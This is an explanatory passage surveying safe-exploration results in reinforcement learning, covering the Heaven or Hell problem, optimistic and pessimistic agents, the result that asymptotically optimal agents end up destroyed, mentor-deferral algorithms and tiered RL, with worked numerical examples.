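Plaut and colleagues use a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why an assumption of this kind is necessary. The agent chooses only once between two actions. One gives a reward of 1 on every step from then on and the other gives 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which.

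Suppose the agent takes the first action with probability p. It has no data yet, so p is the same in both possible worlds. Over T steps, its expected regret is

- (1 − p)T if the first action leads to Heaven
- pT if the second action leads to Heaven.

These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. No learner, optimistic or not, can avoid this, because it has to choose before it can learn anything.

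A safe alternative reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the agent knows an action that always gives 0.6, and it can switch permanently to an untried action that gives either 1 forever or 0 forever. Until it switches, it gets the same rewards in both cases, so it waits the same average number of steps, W. Over T steps, its expected regret is 0.4W if the untried action is good and 0.6(T − W) if it is bad. Whatever W is, at least one of these is 0.24T or more.

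An optimistic agent switches at once, so it loses nothing in the good world and 0.6T in the bad one. An agent that never switches loses 0.4T in the good world.

### Optimal, but perhaps in a trap

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) proves that an optimistic agent eventually acts optimally in a very general setting. The proof does not assume that the agent can recover from errors. The agent starts with a finite list of possible environments that includes the true one. In the simplest version, nothing in these environments is random.

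The agent picks the environment and policy that would give the highest value, and follows that policy. It rules out every environment whose predictions are wrong. If its chosen environment is among them, it picks again from those that remain.

Each wrong choice removes at least one environment, so the wrong choices eventually stop. From then on, the agent gets exactly the rewards that its chosen environment predicts. The true environment is still on the list, so the predicted value is at least as high as the best value the agent could actually get. The agent is therefore acting optimally.

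With M environments, the number of steps on which the agent's value is more than ε below the optimum is at most

M × ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ).

For 100 environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, this is about 2,300 steps. Sunehag and Hutter prove similar long-run results for random environments and for some infinite sets of environments, but they give no limit on the number of steps.

This doesn't contradict the Heaven or Hell result, because the optimum here is the best the agent can do given everything that has happened so far. If the agent's first choice leads to Hell, it rules out the environment it had believed in. Every action is then worth 0, so anything the agent does from the second step onwards is optimal.

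### Why trying everything leads to destruction

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this weak kind of optimality can be dangerous. They study agents that eventually act optimally in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, end up destroyed or incapacitated. The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings nearly the maximum reward forever.

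The first step is to show that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it presses a certain switch only n times, although it keeps getting the chance. Imagine an environment identical to the real one, except that pressing the switch once more brings the maximum reward forever. Because the agent never presses it again, it sees and does the same things in both environments. It therefore keeps passing up the maximum reward in the imaginary environment and never becomes optimal there. The same argument applies to any sequence of actions that a computer could specify.

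Suppose that pressing the switch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time. The agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 presses and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. It can avoid eventual destruction only by losing every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, because an autopilot with no way to crash, for example, would also have lost much of its normal ability.

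The theorem doesn't cover Sunehag and Hutter's agent, because the agent's list of environments doesn't have to include an imaginary one of this kind for every n. The agent can stop exploring, but in Heaven or Hell a single trial can do permanent harm. The theorem does cover a version of posterior sampling for general environments and two agents that explore to gain information.

An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 afterwards, or gives 0 forever. A Bayesian agent with γ = 0.9 tries the second action early on. If that action still gives 0 at step 100, the agent puts the chance that it always will at 102/103. The agent then stops trying it, because another attempt isn't worth losing the 0.5 reward. It may be wrong, since the action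 could start giving 1 at step 101.

### Telling the agent what is dangerous

Designers can also give the agent knowledge it would otherwise have to gain by trial. Plaut and colleagues describe work in which the agent knows from the start exactly which actions cause a catastrophe. An optimistic agent could then explore the remaining actions as usual. In other work, the agent knows one fully safe policy and is reset periodically.

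These methods require someone to have found the dangers, or a safe policy, beforehand. A more general rule allows only actions after which the agent can probably return to its current state. This doesn't require a list of dangers, but it excludes permanent improvements as well as permanent harm, so it rules out both actions in Heaven or Hell.

### Pessimism

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent to handle dangers that nobody has listed. It selects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy whose worst-case value across those models is highest. They adapted the agent from an optimistic one by Sunehag and Hutter that plans for the best case.

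Suppose a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.6. A model with 90% probability predicts that an untried action will give 1 forever, and a model with 8% probability predicts that it will give 0 forever. The agent considers only the first model and tries the new action if β = 0.85, but considers both and stays with the familiar action if β = 0.95.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. The proof reverses the argument about the switch, using an imaginary model that matches the true environment until the event happens, after which all rewards are 0 forever. Until then, every observation fits this model as well as it fits the true environment. If β is high enough, the agent always takes the model into account, so causing the event has a worst-case value of 0.

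The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

(1 − β) / (prior probability of the imaginary model).

The designers don't need to describe the event, but the agent's set of models must include both the true environment and this imaginary one. If the imaginary model has a prior probability of 1 in 100,000, keeping the risk below 5% requires a β of 0.9999995.

This caution applies to good events as well as bad ones. In a post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Michael Cohen writes that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started to act. He also expects such an agent to be less likely to exceed human performance, though he hasn't tried to prove this. The full method takes too much computation unless the set of models is very simple.

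Pessimism also discourages the agent from exploring, so Cohen and Hutter let it defer some decisions to a mentor, such as a human or a policy known to be safe. It defers when the mentor might earn much more, or when every action has a worst-case value of 0. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero, but Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long this takes. The safety guarantee also doesn't cover the mentor's actions.

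### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues' agent Mentee uses a mentor but not pessimism. It explores only by letting the mentor act, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. It has the same two long-run guarantees: it does at least as well as the mentor, and it defers to the mentor less and less.

Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor, posterior sampling and the two information-seeking agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

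However, Mentee is safe only while it explores. It could still enter a trap while exploiting if it wrongly generalised from what it had seen.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves a guarantee that covers the whole run and doesn't require Bayesian reasoning. The payoff on each step is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe on that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through all T steps without one. Regret is the mentor's probability of doing so minus the agent's.

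Plaut, Zhu and Russell require the total added risk of catastrophe to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. This is much stricter than the ordinary regret standard, which only requires the average per step to approach zero. They use the stricter standard because an agent can meet the ordinary one and still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. For example, if the agent adds a risk of 1/√T on each step, its average added risk shrinks to zero as T grows, but over 10,000 steps it takes an added 1% risk 10,000 times.

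The agent never sees its payoffs, so it can learn only by asking the mentor what to do. To apply the mentor's answers in other states, it relies on an assumption called local generalisation. If the agent takes an action that the mentor recommended in a different state, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's choice in the current state by at most L times the distance between the two states. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.02, reusing the action adds a risk of at most 0.002.

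Local generalisation alone is not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell divide the states into many small sections and choose the safe action in each one independently. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, but the agent asks only 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, and about half of those guesses are wrong. With L = 1, a wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000 per step. Over the million steps, however, the agent has less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of avoiding a catastrophe, whereas the mentor is certain to avoid one.

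They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. Their algorithm has two parts:

- A standard learning method predicts the mentor's action, using answers to occasional random questions. This limits how often the agent is wrong.
- If the current state is too far from every state where the mentor, asked for this reason, chose the predicted action, the agent asks for help. This limits the harm from each error.

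Both the total added risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help then approach zero as T grows.

### High reward without resets

An agent can avoid catastrophes and still earn very little reward. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets, while asking for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues later showed that it could, even with infinitely many states.

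Regret here is the gap between the total rewards of the agent and the mentor when both start in the same state and each follows its own path. An agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven therefore has the largest possible regret. The agent can avoid that outcome by asking this mentor one question before its first step.

The proof splits regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would have reached and the loss from taking worse actions in the states the agent reached. If an algorithm's total added risk in the catastrophe problem is at most r, its regret in the MDP is at most (T + 1)r. Since r approaches zero as T increases, regret grows more slowly than T.

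Both regret and the number of questions grow no faster than T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. The table shows this figure as a share of T.

| Dimensions (n) | One million steps | One trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 32% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |

With ten dimensions, the share would not fall to 1% until about 10^44 steps. The agent has to ask about states throughout the space, and the number of regions to cover grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that giving the agent data in advance could help a lot.

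They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a lot of computation and must measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to always detecting when a situation is unfamiliar. It also has to observe the state fully and have a set of policies that includes the mentor's.

The guarantee also depends on how careful the mentor is, because an agent that matches a reckless mentor is also reckless. But the mentor does not have to recognise every danger. Cohen and Hutter note that supervisors who step in only when they see a problem may miss a dangerous sequence of actions, even one they would never carry out themselves.

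### Giving the risk to volunteers

When an agent serves many people, some may be more willing than others to accept the risks of exploration. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a new medical treatment, which volunteers may try while cautious patients prefer a well-tested one. Their method uses an optimistic policy for the volunteers and a pessimistic one for the cautious patients, and both policies learn from the volunteers' results.

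In a bandit problem, the optimistic policy takes the action with the highest upper confidence bound, and the pessimistic policy takes the one with the highest lower bound. In the earlier interval estimation example, one action had succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and another in 65 of 100. The first action's 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 0.76, and the second's from 0.55 to 0.74. The optimistic policy would therefore give volunteers the first action, and the pessimistic policy would give cautious users the second.

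As the optimistic policy learns, it takes the best action more and more often, providing the evidence the pessimistic policy needs. Huang and colleagues prove that the cautious group's expected regret stays below a fixed limit however many episodes there are. The volunteers' regret still grows logarithmically, at close to the best possible rate.

This result requires a positive gap between the best actions and the rest. Without a minimum gap, the cautious group's worst-case regret grows as fast as an ordinary learner's, even if the volunteers do nothing but collect data for the group.

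The arrangement doesn't remove the risk to the volunteers, who may need payment or other compensation. It also assumes that both groups respond in the same way, but a treatment that suits healthy volunteers might harm frail patients. Finally, it assumes that every episode starts afresh, so that harm to one user never affects the next. If all users depended on the same power grid, an experiment on the volunteers could cut off everyone's power.
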